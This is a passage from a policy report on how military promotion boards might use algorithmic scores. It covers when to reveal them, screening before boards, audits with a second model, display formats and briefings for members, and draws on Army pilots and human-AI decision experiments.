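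The experiments varied who made each decision, not when the decision-maker saw a score, so they are not evidence for showing the score early. Under all three procedures, a board member makes the final decision. The main risk of showing the score late is that the procedure will be described in a misleading way. Candidates who hear that "the board rates your file and then the algorithm scores it" may assume that the algorithm can overturn the board. "A member reads and rates your file, checks the rating against a score, and then decides" is harder to misunderstand.

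The preference for a human at the end also doesn't make AI screening at the start harmless, because the human never sees the candidates the system removes.

### Running a provisional rating

An Air Force or Army board could add provisional ratings fairly easily, because every member already reads the full file and scores it alone. The software would hide the algorithmic score until the member submits a provisional rating, save that rating unchanged, and then ask for a final rating in a separate field. In a Navy board, only the briefer can give a provisional rating based on the whole record.

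The organisation must also choose between revealing each score as soon as the member has rated that file and revealing all of them at the end. An immediate reveal is convenient because the file is still fresh in the member's mind. But after 50 files the member will have learned which kinds of files the model tends to score highly, and may start to rate the 51st by guessing its score. That rating would no longer be independent, even though the member has not yet seen the score. Revealing the scores at the end of the round prevents this, but members must then reopen files they read days ago. An Air Force board would avoid this extra work by waiting for the gray zone, when members return to the borderline files anyway. Elsewhere, a daily batch might be a reasonable compromise. None of the experiments compared these schedules.

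A member who knows that a score is coming may also enter a careless placeholder rating and wait for the score. The simplest protection is to make the provisional rating count. The organisation can use it as the member's vote unless the member changes it, or combine it with the score in a formula. With a formula, the member doesn't need to revise the rating, and the score gets exactly the weight that the organisation chose. This is the cleanest way to prevent double counting. It also prevents members from ignoring a late score because they are attached to their first answer.

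If members do revise their ratings by hand, the board needs a way to keep them from ignoring a score shown late. The earlier rule for large differences would do this, because it requires a second reading only where the score could add information. Requiring a reason only when members change their rating would discourage them from using the score, since changing a rating would take more work than keeping it. The form should require a reason in both cases.

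Showing the score later probably adds little time per file, but the time adds up over a whole board. The radiologists in Fogliato's study took no longer when they gave provisional answers. In the German experiment, the group that saw the ranking late took somewhat longer on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. For a member who reads 225 files a day, an extra ten seconds on each would take about 38 minutes. Rereading one file in ten, for two minutes each, would take about 45 minutes.

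### Which procedure suits which board

Showing the score after a provisional rating is the best starting point for a board whose members each read the full file and rate it alone. The case for this is strongest when the organisation doesn't yet know how accurate the score is for its own candidates, because an early score does most harm when it is wrong. It is also the right order when staff will add the score to members' ratings, because a score shown earlier would influence those ratings and then be counted again. Members may hardly use a late score, though, unless the organisation pairs it with a formula or a rule for large differences between the score and their ratings.

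Showing the score beside the file makes sense under narrower conditions. The organisation should have tested the score against later outcomes and found it clearly more accurate than its board members. It should also accept that members will sometimes follow the score when it is wrong, in return for following it more often when it is right. Tools that highlight passages in a file also suit this display, because members can check the passages immediately. If members see the score while rating, their ratings should be final, with no further weight given to the score.

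Showing the score before the file suits a board that can't read every file with equal care and has to decide how to divide its time. The university in the admissions trial used its scores in roughly this way. The score should then determine the order or depth of reading, and members should base their ratings on the file. To keep the two separate, staff can use the scores to schedule the reading without showing them to the members who will do it. A member who is given extra time for a file but doesn't see its score has less to anchor on.

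## Choosing which candidates and which reviewers see the score

After an organisation decides when a score appears, it must still decide which candidates get one and who may see it. Staff can show board members a score for every candidate, only for borderline candidates, or only for those on whom the model and the board disagree. They can also use the score to screen out files before the board meets. Or they can withhold it from the board and give it to an auditor, who compares it with the board's finished list.

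| Scope | Who gains attention | Errors that become hard to see | Who can correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file | Candidates with high or surprising scores | Members' gradual drift towards wrong scores | Any member who reads the file |
| Screen before the board | Candidates who pass the screen | Good candidates below the line | Only someone who knows whom the screen removed |
| Borderline files only | Candidates near the selection line | Wrong scores that settle close calls | Members, at the second reading |
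| Disagreements only | Candidates whom the model and the board rate very differently | Mistakes that the model and the board share | Members, at the second reading |
| Auditor only | Nobody until the board has finished | Mistakes that the auditor's model and the board share | Whoever approves the list |

Scoring every file treats all candidates alike and is the simplest rule to run, but most of the scores can't change the board's decision. If a board would select 200 of 1,000 officers and reject 600 regardless of their scores, the scores matter only for the other 200. On the 800 clear files, the score will usually match a board member's own judgment, so the member may come to trust it and then trust it on the 200 hard files too, where it may be much less accurate.

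### How the Army screened candidates for command

The Army has used an algorithm to screen candidates in real decisions. In 2019 it began piloting the Command Assessment Program, in which candidates for command took five days of physical, written, verbal and psychological tests. The tests needed a lot of staff, so the Army first convened boards to read files and decide whom to invite. Inviting candidates for battalion command took six to eight weeks. In 2023 an algorithm replaced eight of these boards and the whole process took less than 18 hours, according to an Army release on DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service.

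DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* describes the Army's model, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The model used the senior rater's short written comment and the boxes that the senior rater and the rater ticked on each evaluation. Senior raters can put at most 49 percent of officers in the top box, and raters have a similar limit. The Army's team trained the model on about 300,000 past evaluations. For 96.4 percent of individual evaluations, the model's score was within half a point of a human's.

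The team ran the model on a Thursday night and sent the ranked list to the Army's branches, such as infantry and military intelligence. On Friday morning, the branches checked the list and could nominate officers they thought the algorithm had missed. Army leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions, and the commanding general had the list by about 2 pm. With so little time, the branches probably checked who was on the list and who was missing rather than reading every file afresh.

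The 96.4 percent figure describes single evaluations, but an officer's rank depends on several. If an officer has five evaluations and errors occur at random, the chance that at least one is off by more than half a point is 1 − 0.964⁵, or about 17 percent. Random errors would partly cancel out across the five, but errors caused by how a whole community writes its evaluations would push all five scores in the same direction.

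In October 2025 Major General Hope Rampy, the head of Army Human Resources Command, described an error of this kind, saying that one year's algorithm had left out military intelligence officers because of the wording in their evaluations. Staff had to add more than 30 officers by hand, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process*. MeriTalk reports that the number has since fallen to fewer than five a year, a drop Rampy attributed to retraining.

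Retraining may well have improved the algorithm, but these figures count only the mistakes that someone noticed and corrected. People are likely to notice when a branch has hardly any names on a list, or when a well-known officer is missing. They are less likely to notice the absence of an officer with no advocate and a badly written evaluation. The true number of wrongly excluded officers could therefore be higher. Neither outlet reported how many officers the algorithm rejected each year, so an error rate is impossible to calculate.

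Human boards make such mistakes too. Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the Army's project, told DefenseScoop that her team had examined cases where the model and human reviewers differed sharply. Sometimes a reviewer had missed something or scored too harshly, and in several cases the team thought the model's score was fairer. The developers were judging their own model, but their opinion is still a reason to compare a screen with the hurried human reading it replaces.

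A model trained to match human scores will repeat human mistakes. An officer whom a board had ranked last of 30 from the files came first in the five-day assessment, according to Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*. The example comes from an article by two generals who were promoting the assessment, and one case can't show how often this happened. But if the Army had invited only the top half of that board's ranking to the assessment, it would not have learned how well this officer could do.

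Officials also say that the Army's newer tool ignores names, branches and ranks. That would not prevent another failure like the one with military intelligence, because the wording of evaluations still differs between branches. The 2023 model did not use branch either, but its developers kept each officer's branch, race and gender so that they could check the results for bias. Keeping this information is the more useful safeguard, since staff can't compare removal rates between branches without knowing each officer's branch.

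### The plan for enlisted boards and what has happened since

The Army's October 2025 plan extends screening to noncommissioned officers (sergeants). Rampy said their boards review thousands of records, including some from uncompetitive soldiers whom the boards must still rank. The pilot checks for prerequisites such as schooling and job history. The Army has also built an algorithm that scores evaluation reports.

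Screening for a missing course would be very different from screening for a low evaluation score. A soldier can check whether a course is missing and settle any dispute with a certificate. The score is a model's estimate, and the soldier may never learn what caused it. Neither Task & Purpose nor MeriTalk makes clear whether a low score alone could remove a file.

A soldier whom a screen wrongly removes could lose more than a promotion. The boards rank NCOs within their specialties, and the U.S. Army's *NCO Evaluation Board Changes* explains that the ranking also informs training, special assignments and retention. The Army would therefore need another way to rank the soldiers whom a screen removes, or a rule for treating them in those other decisions.

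The Army had already cancelled the Command Assessment Program when Rampy spoke, as Fletcher (2025) reported on 2 September in *Army cancels Biden era promotion program aimed at eliminating bias*. The Army went back to boards that rank officers for command from their files. On 12 January 2026 the Army's Chief of Staff approved the new rankings of colonels and lieutenant colonels for fiscal year 2027, according to an Army message reposted by Army National Guard AGR Jobs (2026).

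Little public evidence shows how far enlisted screening has gone. A May 2026 message on the same site said that the latest staff sergeant board had evaluated all NCOs in the zone of consideration, which suggests that the board considered everyone eligible. Army National Guard AGR Jobs gives no error figures for a screen. *Army Human Resources continuous transformation* (Nieves, 2026), an Army account of its personnel reforms, mentions AI for routine personnel actions and inquiries, but not for boards.

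Officials said in 2025 that they needed more authority from Congress before they could screen officers for promotion. The personnel summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists three sections on officer policy, none of them about AI. The Congressional Research Service's July note on selected promotion provisions, *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), doesn't list any about AI either. Neither document covers the final law, so Congress could still add the authority.

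### Why a screen can decide more than a displayed score

Tom Malejko, who built the Army's model, said the Army was using it to give leaders more time with competitive candidates, not necessarily to select anyone. That is a fair description only for candidates who pass the screen, because a candidate must pass it before the board can select them. A displayed score can lower the chance that the board selects a candidate, while a screen can rule the candidate out whatever the board would have thought of them.

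Suppose 1,000 officers compete for 300 places, and a screen removes the 400 with the lowest scores. If those 400 include 1 percent of the 300 officers the board would have selected, no board member reads these three officers' files, and their places go to the next three in the board's ranking.

Now suppose that members read all 1,000 files and see scores only for 200 borderline candidates, who compete for the last 100 places. If the scores change who gets 10 of those places, they change more outcomes than the screen did. But members have read every file, and if they recorded provisional ratings before seeing the scores, staff can identify the candidates whose results changed. With the screen, the model alone rejects 400 people, and nobody knows which three the board would have selected.

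At two minutes a file, the screen saves each member 800 minutes of reading, or more than 13 hours. If members spent all that time on the remaining 600 files, they could give each one 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The more careful reading might improve more than three decisions, in which case the screen would help overall, but only if members use the extra time to read rather than to finish early.

One group can also have a much higher error rate than the overall 1 percent. If the board would have selected 10 military intelligence officers, and all three lost officers came from that branch, the branch would lose 30 percent of its selections.

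Sampling the removed files is a weak way to protect the current year's candidates. If staff pick 40 of the 400 at random and send them to the board, there is about a 27 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of the three. To raise that chance to 95 percent, staff would need to send about 250 files, which would cancel most of the saving.

Small samples are still worthwhile because an organization can pool them across boards. The Army's secretariat, for example, runs more than 80 boards a year, according to Federal News Network's *Army pilots using AI to streamline selection boards*. Without any sample, members never rate the removed files, so next year's training data will contain no case in which the model scored someone low and the board disagreed.

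The best time to count a screen's errors is therefore before it removes anyone. The Army planned a trial in which the algorithm would score about 1,800 records while traditional boards worked as usual. With both a score and a board result for every record, staff can test any cut-off and see whom it would have removed.

They also need a rule for choosing the cut-off. Let *p* be the chance that the board would select a candidate, *c* the cost of reading one file and *L* the cost of losing a candidate whom the board would have selected. Removing a file makes sense only if

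*p* × *L* < *c*, or *p* < *c* / *L*

If the organisation considers one lost candidate as bad as 100 unnecessary readings, it should remove only files with less than a 1 percent chance of selection. In the example, three of the 400 removed candidates would have been selected, an average chance of 0.75 percent. That average includes many hopeless files, so the chance may have been above 1 percent for files just below the line. If all three candidates were among the 100 files closest to the line, the chance in that group was 3 percent. The screen should then have removed only the lowest 300 files, which would have saved three-quarters as much reading time without losing any of the three.

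### Scores for borderline candidates

A board has most to gain from extra information about borderline candidates, because its own ratings hardly separate them, but models also have trouble with these candidates. One reason, according to Gelder and colleagues, is that the number of promotions a service needs changes from year to year, and the standard changes with it. An outstanding officer would be promoted in any year, but someone in the middle might succeed one year and fail the next with the same file, so past decisions give a model conflicting examples.

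Ranking itself is another reason. If scores follow a bell curve, many candidates are crowded in the middle and few are at the top. A second model that scores an officer 0.3 standard deviations higher, a fairly small difference, would move the officer ranked 300th of 1,000, exactly at the selection line, up about 95 places. The same difference would move the officer ranked 23rd up only 12 places. Two equally good models can therefore agree on the best candidates and disagree about many of those near the line. The two models in the admissions trial, for example, gave most applicants different deciles.

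This matters less if borderline candidates are about equally good, since choosing the wrong one does the organisation little harm. Even a slightly informative score would be better than a coin toss. The risk is a consistent bias, like the racial bias that Wilson's participants adopted from their tool. A score that slightly favours one commissioning source could sway decisions about borderline candidates towards that source year after year.

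An organisation should therefore test a score on borderline officers whom earlier boards promoted, and check whether those with higher scores did better in the next grade. Accuracy across the whole pool is not enough, because a score can separate the best officers from the worst and still fail this test. If it fails, the board would do better to use the time for another reading of the file.

### When a score appears only sometimes

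Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person making the decision. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with advice that followed a fixed rule, and they responded more positively to the advice they got.

McLaughlin and Spiess studied the question with mathematical models. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) considers people who treat a recommendation as a default they are reluctant to reject, and shows how withholding some risk scores can improve results. Their later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), includes a company whose system advises hiring managers on candidates. The system can recommend hiring, recommend rejection or make no recommendation. When it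 makes none, the manager has to make an active decision, which helps if the manager has information about the candidate that the system lacks.

This adds to the case for withholding scores for unusual careers. It gives less support to showing scores only to settle borderline cases, because the model isn't necessarily more accurate than the board about candidates close to the line. McLaughlin and Spiess also note Noti and Chen's finding that people rely more on advice when a system withholds some of it. A board that sees scores only for borderline candidates may therefore give those scores more weight than if every file had one, and a little extra weight can decide the result for these candidates.

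Related research examines which cases an organisation should leave to the algorithm and which it should pass to a person. The aim is to give each case to whichever will handle it better, after allowing for the time the person would spend. A screen lets the model make the final decision to reject a candidate but never to select one, so all the model's final mistakes fall on candidates with low scores.

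Members may also draw conclusions from whether a score is shown. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) examines systems that choose which information to show. It finds that the best design is more complicated if people also consider why they are seeing something, and that this design may confuse people who don't. If staff withhold a score because an officer's career is unusual, a member might take the blank field as a bad sign. The organisation can reduce this risk by telling members the rule for showing scores and basing it on something they already know, such as whether a file is in the gray zone.

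### Scores where the model and the board disagree

This works like the earlier rule for large differences, but staff compare the score with the whole board's rating instead of one member's. The screen removed three officers whom the model ranked in the bottom 400 but the board would have ranked in the top 300. Here, staff would return those officers' files for another reading, and the board could still select them. Each of the model's mistakes would add a few minutes of reading instead of denying an officer a promotion. However, members must read all 1,000 files.

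The Army team's review of outliers gives some reason to expect useful results, since it found both reviewers' oversights and badly written evaluations. Staff can return a file and ask members to read it again without showing them the score, so that members have no exact number to anchor on.

Members could still guess the direction of the disagreement. Someone who gave an officer 9.5 out of 10 and gets the file back will realise that the model's score was low. Staff could hide this by also returning some files on which the model and the board agree. If they returned 30 of each kind, members couldn't tell which were which, but would have 60 files to reread instead of 30. Members would also catch a few of the mistakes that the model and the board share, all of which they would miss if staff returned only the files with disagreements.

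### An audit with a second model

Gelder and colleagues propose an audit in which the Secretary's staff check the board's finished list against a hidden model, which isn't meant to outperform the board. A single rejection of an officer the model ranked high proves little, because the board may have had a good reason. It is more informative if the board passed over most of the highly ranked officers in one specialty. The Secretary already reviews the board's recommendations and settles any concerns about them, according to the Congressional Research Service, and so has the authority to act on what the staff find.

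The comparison has to allow for changes in the number of places. If a service promotes 300 officers one year and 240 the next, a model with a fixed cut-off would still project about 300 promotions, and the staff would see about 60 apparent mistakes. They can avoid this by having the model select as many officers as the board did.

Members should know that the audit exists, but not what the model projects. If they could see or guess its projections, they might vote in line with them to avoid questions afterwards, and the audit would then measure agreement that it had caused.

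The audit's main weakness remains an error that both models share. Suppose a displayed score leads a board to pass over ten good officers, and the audit model would normally flag eight of them. If the audit model makes the same error on seven of the ten, it will flag only two or three. The board, the displayed score and the audit all agree on the rest, which looks like strong confirmation.

To avoid this, the organisation has to build the two models differently. Two models that used the text of the same evaluations could both have marked down military intelligence officers, while one that used only schools and assignments might not have. If the audit model is trained on the decisions of boards that had seen the displayed score, it will also partly learn to imitate that score. Training it on decisions made before the score was displayed, or on candidates' later performance, avoids this problem.

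Gelder and colleagues describe a test that could reveal some shared errors. Developers train three versions of a model on data ending five years ago, two years ago and today, and apply all three to current candidates. The test is meant for groups whose opportunities have recently changed, such as women in combat roles, because a model trained on older careers may score them inaccurately. If the versions score a group differently, outdated data may be the cause. The test would miss an error that has been in the data all along, such as one branch's habit of writing modest evaluations, because it would affect all three versions.

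If an organisation uses a screen, the second model is more useful for checking the removed files than for checking the finished list. Staff could return 30 removed candidates to the board, choosing those the second model ranks highest, and add 10 more chosen at random from the rest. The 30 are more likely to include someone the screen wrongly removed, as long as the models differ, and the 10 may reveal errors that both models make. Staff should do this before the board adjourns, so that members can still vote on them.

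## Choosing how to display the score and what to tell members

Staff can show board members the same prediction as an exact number, a band or a rank, and can add a range, an explanation or a recommended vote. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly outside selection boards. Some common advice, though, is based only on judgment.

### One captain in three formats

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 captains a score out of 100, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 66.1 and a standard deviation of 10. A captain with a score of 71 is 312th. If staff divide the captains by score into ten equal-sized bands, with 10 as the highest, this captain is in band 7.

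All three displays are accurate, but members may read them differently. "71 out of 100" looks like a mediocre exam mark, and a member might also take it for a 71 percent chance of something. "Band 7 of 10" sounds comfortably above average. "Ranked 312th of 1,000" sounds like a rejection if the service has 300 places, because the captain is 12 places below the line. These readings are guesses, since no experiment described here compared the three formats. But CNA found that few people understand the "relative value" on Marine fitness reports, which suggests that boards do misread numbers.

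A rank also depends on who else is competing, so the same captain could be 250th next year with an unchanged file. Gelder and colleagues leave open whether the automated summaries that Defense Department policy allows may compare an officer with other candidates. A service should settle that question before it shows ranks to a board.

Bands hide small differences between most candidates and exaggerate them at the cuts.

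| Captain | Score | Rank | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.0 | 386th | 7 |
| B | 71.0 | 312th | 7 |
| C | 71.5 | 295th | 8 |

Captains A and B look identical because they share a band, although their scores are 2 points apart. Captain C appears to be a whole band better than B, with a score only half a point higher. With ten bands, this problem is common, because about 280 of the 1,000 captains have scores within half a point of a cut. With three bands, cut after the 300th and 700th places, only about 70 do. But crossing a cut then moves a captain from "middle" to "top", which probably influences a vote more.

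The best evidence that cutoffs matter comes from Fogliato's study, in which radiologists reported findings just above the AI tool's threshold far more often than those just below it. The admissions officers in Lee's trial hardly reacted to the deciles they saw, but the trial had no comparison group that saw exact scores.

Gelder and colleagues advise developers to state any threshold that turns a model's probabilities into categories. Staff could also label captains who are close to a threshold, for example as "7, close to 8". If a formula combines the score with members' ratings, it should use the exact score even if the screen shows a rounded one, because rounding discards information and the display doesn't affect how a formula weights the score.

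Staff could also show the score on the scale that members use to vote. If the officer ranked 312th at an earlier board had an average rating of 8.0, staff could show the 312th-ranked score as 8.0. Members could then compare it with their own rating. But they could also copy it easily, so this format suits a score that appears only after members have given a provisional rating.

### Why a number can outweigh a page of prose

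People give extra weight to information shown as a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in 20 experiments on hiring, donations, hotels and other choices. In one, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was 95 percent likely to advance and 70 percent likely to stay with the company. The other was 80 percent likely to advance and 90 percent likely to stay. The researchers showed each likelihood as a number or as a phrase, and told participants what the phrases meant ("almost certain" was 95 percent).

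| Likelihoods shown as numbers | Participants who chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Advancing only | 44.2% |
| Staying only | 21.8% |

Participants made similar choices whether everything was in words or in numbers. When the formats were mixed, they more often chose the engineer who was better on the quality given as a number.

Much of a promotion file is prose, and an algorithmic score may be the only number that sums up the whole candidate. Members may therefore give it extra weight even if staff don't highlight it. Chang and colleagues didn't test algorithmic scores, and their participants read only a few lines about each option. But the effect also appeared when people judged one option at a time, as board members do.

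Board members may not notice this influence. In a related experiment about restaurants, people were about equally likely to call cost the more important factor whether they saw the cost or the travel time as a number. Picking members who are good with numbers would not help. The effect was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, and measured mathematical ability made no detectable difference.

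Giving the number extra weight does harm only if the number is a worse guide than the prose. In one study, 1,000 people each hired one of two workers and earned money for every trivia question that worker answered correctly. They saw the workers' results in a maths game and an angles game, one as a number and the other as a bar. When the maths result was shown as a number, 66.5 percent hired the worker who was better at maths, compared with 54.5 percent when it was shown as a bar. The maths result predicted trivia performance better than the angles result did, so participants earned about 6 percent less when the angles result was shown as the number.

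Making a number vaguer doesn't seem to remove the effect. It persisted when people choosing between two internship applicants saw one grade as a letter and the other as a range such as 93 to 97 percent, and when the researchers replaced a single estimated price with a range. "Band 7" would therefore probably keep much of the influence of "71", while a verbal band such as "above average" might lose some of it. The effect disappeared when scores out of 100 became awkward fractions such as 51/68, but scores that are so hard to read wouldn't help members.

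Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports the researchers' advice that presenters stress the magnitude of anything they can't quantify. Staff could do this by putting a short factual line, such as "commanded a company through an eleven-month deployment", beside the score in the same type, though nobody has tested this on a board.

### One total or several scores

In Gelder and colleagues' scenario, the service showed several measures to emphasise aspects of performance that boards may have overlooked or found hard to quantify. But several scores take up more of the screen than one, so they may draw more attention away from the file.

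Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested whether separate scores make people check more carefully than a single score does. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to shortlist five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. Some saw one matching percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. For each job, the researchers made the dashboard overrate two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrate one by overlooking an academic title. These errors were visible only on an applicant's own pages, not on the overview page.

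People who saw separate ratings spent longer on the overview page (181 seconds compared with 106 for the first job, and 106 compared with 63 for the second), probably because they had three ratings to read instead of one. They didn't open detectably more of the applicants' pages, and they made about as many correct selections (4.3 and 4.4 out of five, compared with 4.2 and 4.3). These results don't support the recommendation in the paper's abstract to use less aggregated data to reduce automation bias.

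Separate scores can even make errors harder to catch. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. All saw an AI system's overall verdict, which was right for 75 percent of the cars. Depending on their group, they also saw a written explanation, two component verdicts (one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications), or both.

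| Display | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With component verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Across the groups with and without explanations, component verdicts raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8 to 74.7 percent (p = 0.004). They also lowered the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 41.9 to 35.8 percent (p = 0.04). So people followed the system more, whether or not it was right. Their decisions improved by about 2 points overall, which could be due to chance. Even the group with the richest display did worse than someone would have done by copying every verdict.

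The change came entirely from cars on which the component verdicts agreed. For those cars, people who saw the components overruled 25 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 percent for people who saw only the overall verdict. When the components disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right equally often in both cases, which meant agreement was no evidence that its advice was correct. If a board's component scores disagree mainly when the model is wrong, members might learn to treat disagreement as a warning, but the participants in this study got no feedback that could have taught them to do so.

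All the verdicts in this experiment came from the same language model. Component scores shown to a promotion board would have a similar weakness if they were based on the same evaluations, because one generous evaluator could raise all of them. A member who sees three high scores may count them as three separate reasons to select the officer.

Component scores make most sense when they predict different outcomes that the board has to trade off. The display should label each score with the outcome it predicts, such as "likely to stay five years", and the organisation should tell members what to do if the scores conflict. If the components are only intermediate steps towards one prediction, a single score is probably better. This is a judgment, but it fits the results of both experiments.

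### Ranges and confidence

Adding a range shows how little a precise rank may mean. If the captain's 71 could reasonably be anything from 66 to 76, the rank could fall anywhere from 504th to 161st, and the band anywhere from 5 to 9.

A range of this kind usually shows how much the score would change if developers trained the model on slightly different data, not how often officers with that score turn out differently than predicted. If 71 means a 71 percent chance of qualifying for command, about 29 of every 100 officers with that score won't qualify, even if every retrained version of the model gives exactly 71. A narrow range could therefore make members overconfident. The display should include how often similar predictions have been wrong, which also explains what the score means.

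*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) provides some evidence that displaying a system's confidence helps. Its 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with one of six additional displays. Wrong suggestions led participants to abandon 94 of 203 answers that they had got right alone. The 18 people who saw the AI's confidence alongside their own became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), although their trust in the system didn't change detectably.

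The confidence display may not account for the whole effect. Everyone saw it on their third attempt at a question, after already seeing the AI's answer, and the group was only 18 people. A board would also need accurate confidence figures, which staff can check using data on past officers. Of the predictions given 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent should have come true.

A range won't help much when a score is very uncertain. If the model's training data includes only a few careers like the candidate's, it is more honest to display "no reliable score" than a number with a very wide range, which a hurried member may read as its midpoint.

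### A recommendation or only the facts

Staff could leave out the prediction and use software only to organise the facts, for example by listing every officer's assignments and evaluation marks in the same order. They could also go further than a score and display "select" or "do not select".

The closest test took place in emergency medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers 12 simulated cases of injured children. The providers had limited time to decide whether each child needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. They handled some cases without AI support, some with an AI summary of the patient's information, and others with the summary plus a recommendation that was occasionally wrong.

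Providers made correct decisions more often with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions. But the two AI displays didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that adding the recommendation to the summary improved decisions. Neither display slowed the providers down. Some liked using the recommendation to check their own decision, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

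This is weak support for having software give recommendations to a board. An injured child's need for a transfusion doesn't depend on other patients, but whether a captain should get a place depends on how many places there are and who else is competing. A "select" label also divides candidates at the selection line, where the scores are least able to separate them. If the software recommends anything, recommending that members read a file again is safer than recommending how to vote.

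### Position, size and colour

Salience depends partly on layout. Kupfer and colleagues cite a review of medical decision-support systems which found that a dominant position on the screen affected automation bias. That is the only evidence on screen position in this report, and none of the experiments varied how large the score appeared on the screen.

The effect of colour is no better tested. The hiring managers in Hoffman's study saw test results as green, yellow or red, but no comparison group saw the same results as plain numbers. Still, red and green have familiar meanings, so a green box around "band 8" suggests that the member should select the officer, even if members are told that the score is one input among many.

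The cautious choice is to show the score in the same typeface, size and colour as the other fields, below the evaluations. Staff should also check the order in which files open. If the software sorts them by score, members who know this can work out roughly where each captain ranks without seeing the scores. Random or alphabetical order avoids this. The exception is a board that uses the score to schedule its reading.

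### Explanations on the screen or behind a click

The explanations in Mishra's experiment did slightly better than the component verdicts. They raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong advice that people overruled fell only from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. But the explanations didn't make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Explanations didn't protect Cecil's participants from wrong advice either.

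Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. An explanation for a board should therefore send members back to the file. For example, "The 2023 evaluation, page 4, lowered the score most" is more useful than "Strong overall record" because it identifies a passage that members can read in seconds and may interpret differently. A list of documents that the model didn't use would be just as helpful.

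An explanation behind a click takes less space and attention than one on the main screen, but members in a hurry may never open it. Kupfer's dashboard, for example, had an overview page and showed further details on request. Participants who looked at more of the applicants' pages tended to make more correct selections, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. As with Malin's dashboard, this may only be because careful people both check more and choose better.

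None of these experiments compared an explanation on the main screen with the same explanation behind a click. A reasonable compromise is to show one line naming the most influential passage and let members click to see the rest. The software could open the full explanation automatically when a member's rating and the score differ widely.

### Do warnings and reminders work?

Kupfer's experiment also varied what people were told before they started. One group got only a general description of the dashboard. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that they therefore had to check all the relevant information before deciding. A third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

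| Instruction | People | Detail pages visited, first job | Correct selections out of 5, first job | Correct selections out of 5, second job | Own rating of decision, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 28 | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Possible system errors | 33 | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Personal responsibility | 32 | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

The warning about errors led people to check more, but only on some measures. For the first job, the warned group visited nearly twice as many detail pages as the group given general information. For the second, they spent about 32 seconds instead of 15 on transcripts of chatbot interviews with the applicants, but these didn't reveal the dashboard's errors. For both jobs, they spent less time on average on the applicants' main pages.

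This extra checking didn't lead to significantly more correct selections. All three groups averaged more than four out of five, so there was little room for improvement, and a harder task might have shown a benefit. The warned group also rated its own decisions higher than the group given general information did. A general warning could therefore make board members more confident without making them more accurate.

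People who were reminded of their responsibility reported feeling more responsible afterwards, but they didn't detectably check more or choose better. Kupfer and colleagues point to earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. A board could apply this by asking members to record which parts of the file they compared with the score, which is more specific than telling them the decision is theirs.

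Showing members the score's errors in training may work better than warning them. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments on process control in which people who had encountered a system's errors in training relied on it less afterwards. Air Force board members already score practice records before a board begins. Staff could add algorithmic scores to old records of officers whose later careers they know, including some whose scores were badly wrong. The practice set should contain errors at about their real rate, because too many would teach members to ignore a useful score.

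### A specimen briefing

This specimen is for a board that shows the score after a provisional rating. It includes the points that Gelder and colleagues recommend, and its figures are invented.

> The score estimates the chance that a captain will qualify for command within ten years of promotion to major. It is not a recommendation to select. The model uses evaluations, schools and assignments up to 1 March, but not letters to the board, adverse findings or anything added to the file since then. Of every 100 officers promoted with scores near 71, about 71 later qualified for command and 29 did not. The model has made larger errors for special tactics officers and for officers with a career break, so their files show no score. Rate each file before you open the score. The screen also shows the score converted to our scale of 6 to 10. If the converted score is 2 points or more from your rating,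 reread the file and look for anything the model does not use. Then keep or change your rating, and write one sentence explaining why. If the gap is smaller, leave your rating as it is. A score close to your rating does not prove you right, because you and the model have relied on the same evaluations.

Experiments support some parts of this briefing better than others.

| Part of the briefing | Basis |
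|---|---|
| Rate the file first | Experiments in medicine and other fields, but none in a real board |
| The score can be wrong | One experiment, in which a general warning increased checking but not correct selections |
| How often it is wrong | Limited support from a small experiment on displayed confidence |
| What it predicts and which data it uses | Expert advice, untested |
| For whom it errs most | Expert advice, untested |
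| Reread the file if the gap is 2 points or more | Judgment, adapted from the Air Force's split rule |
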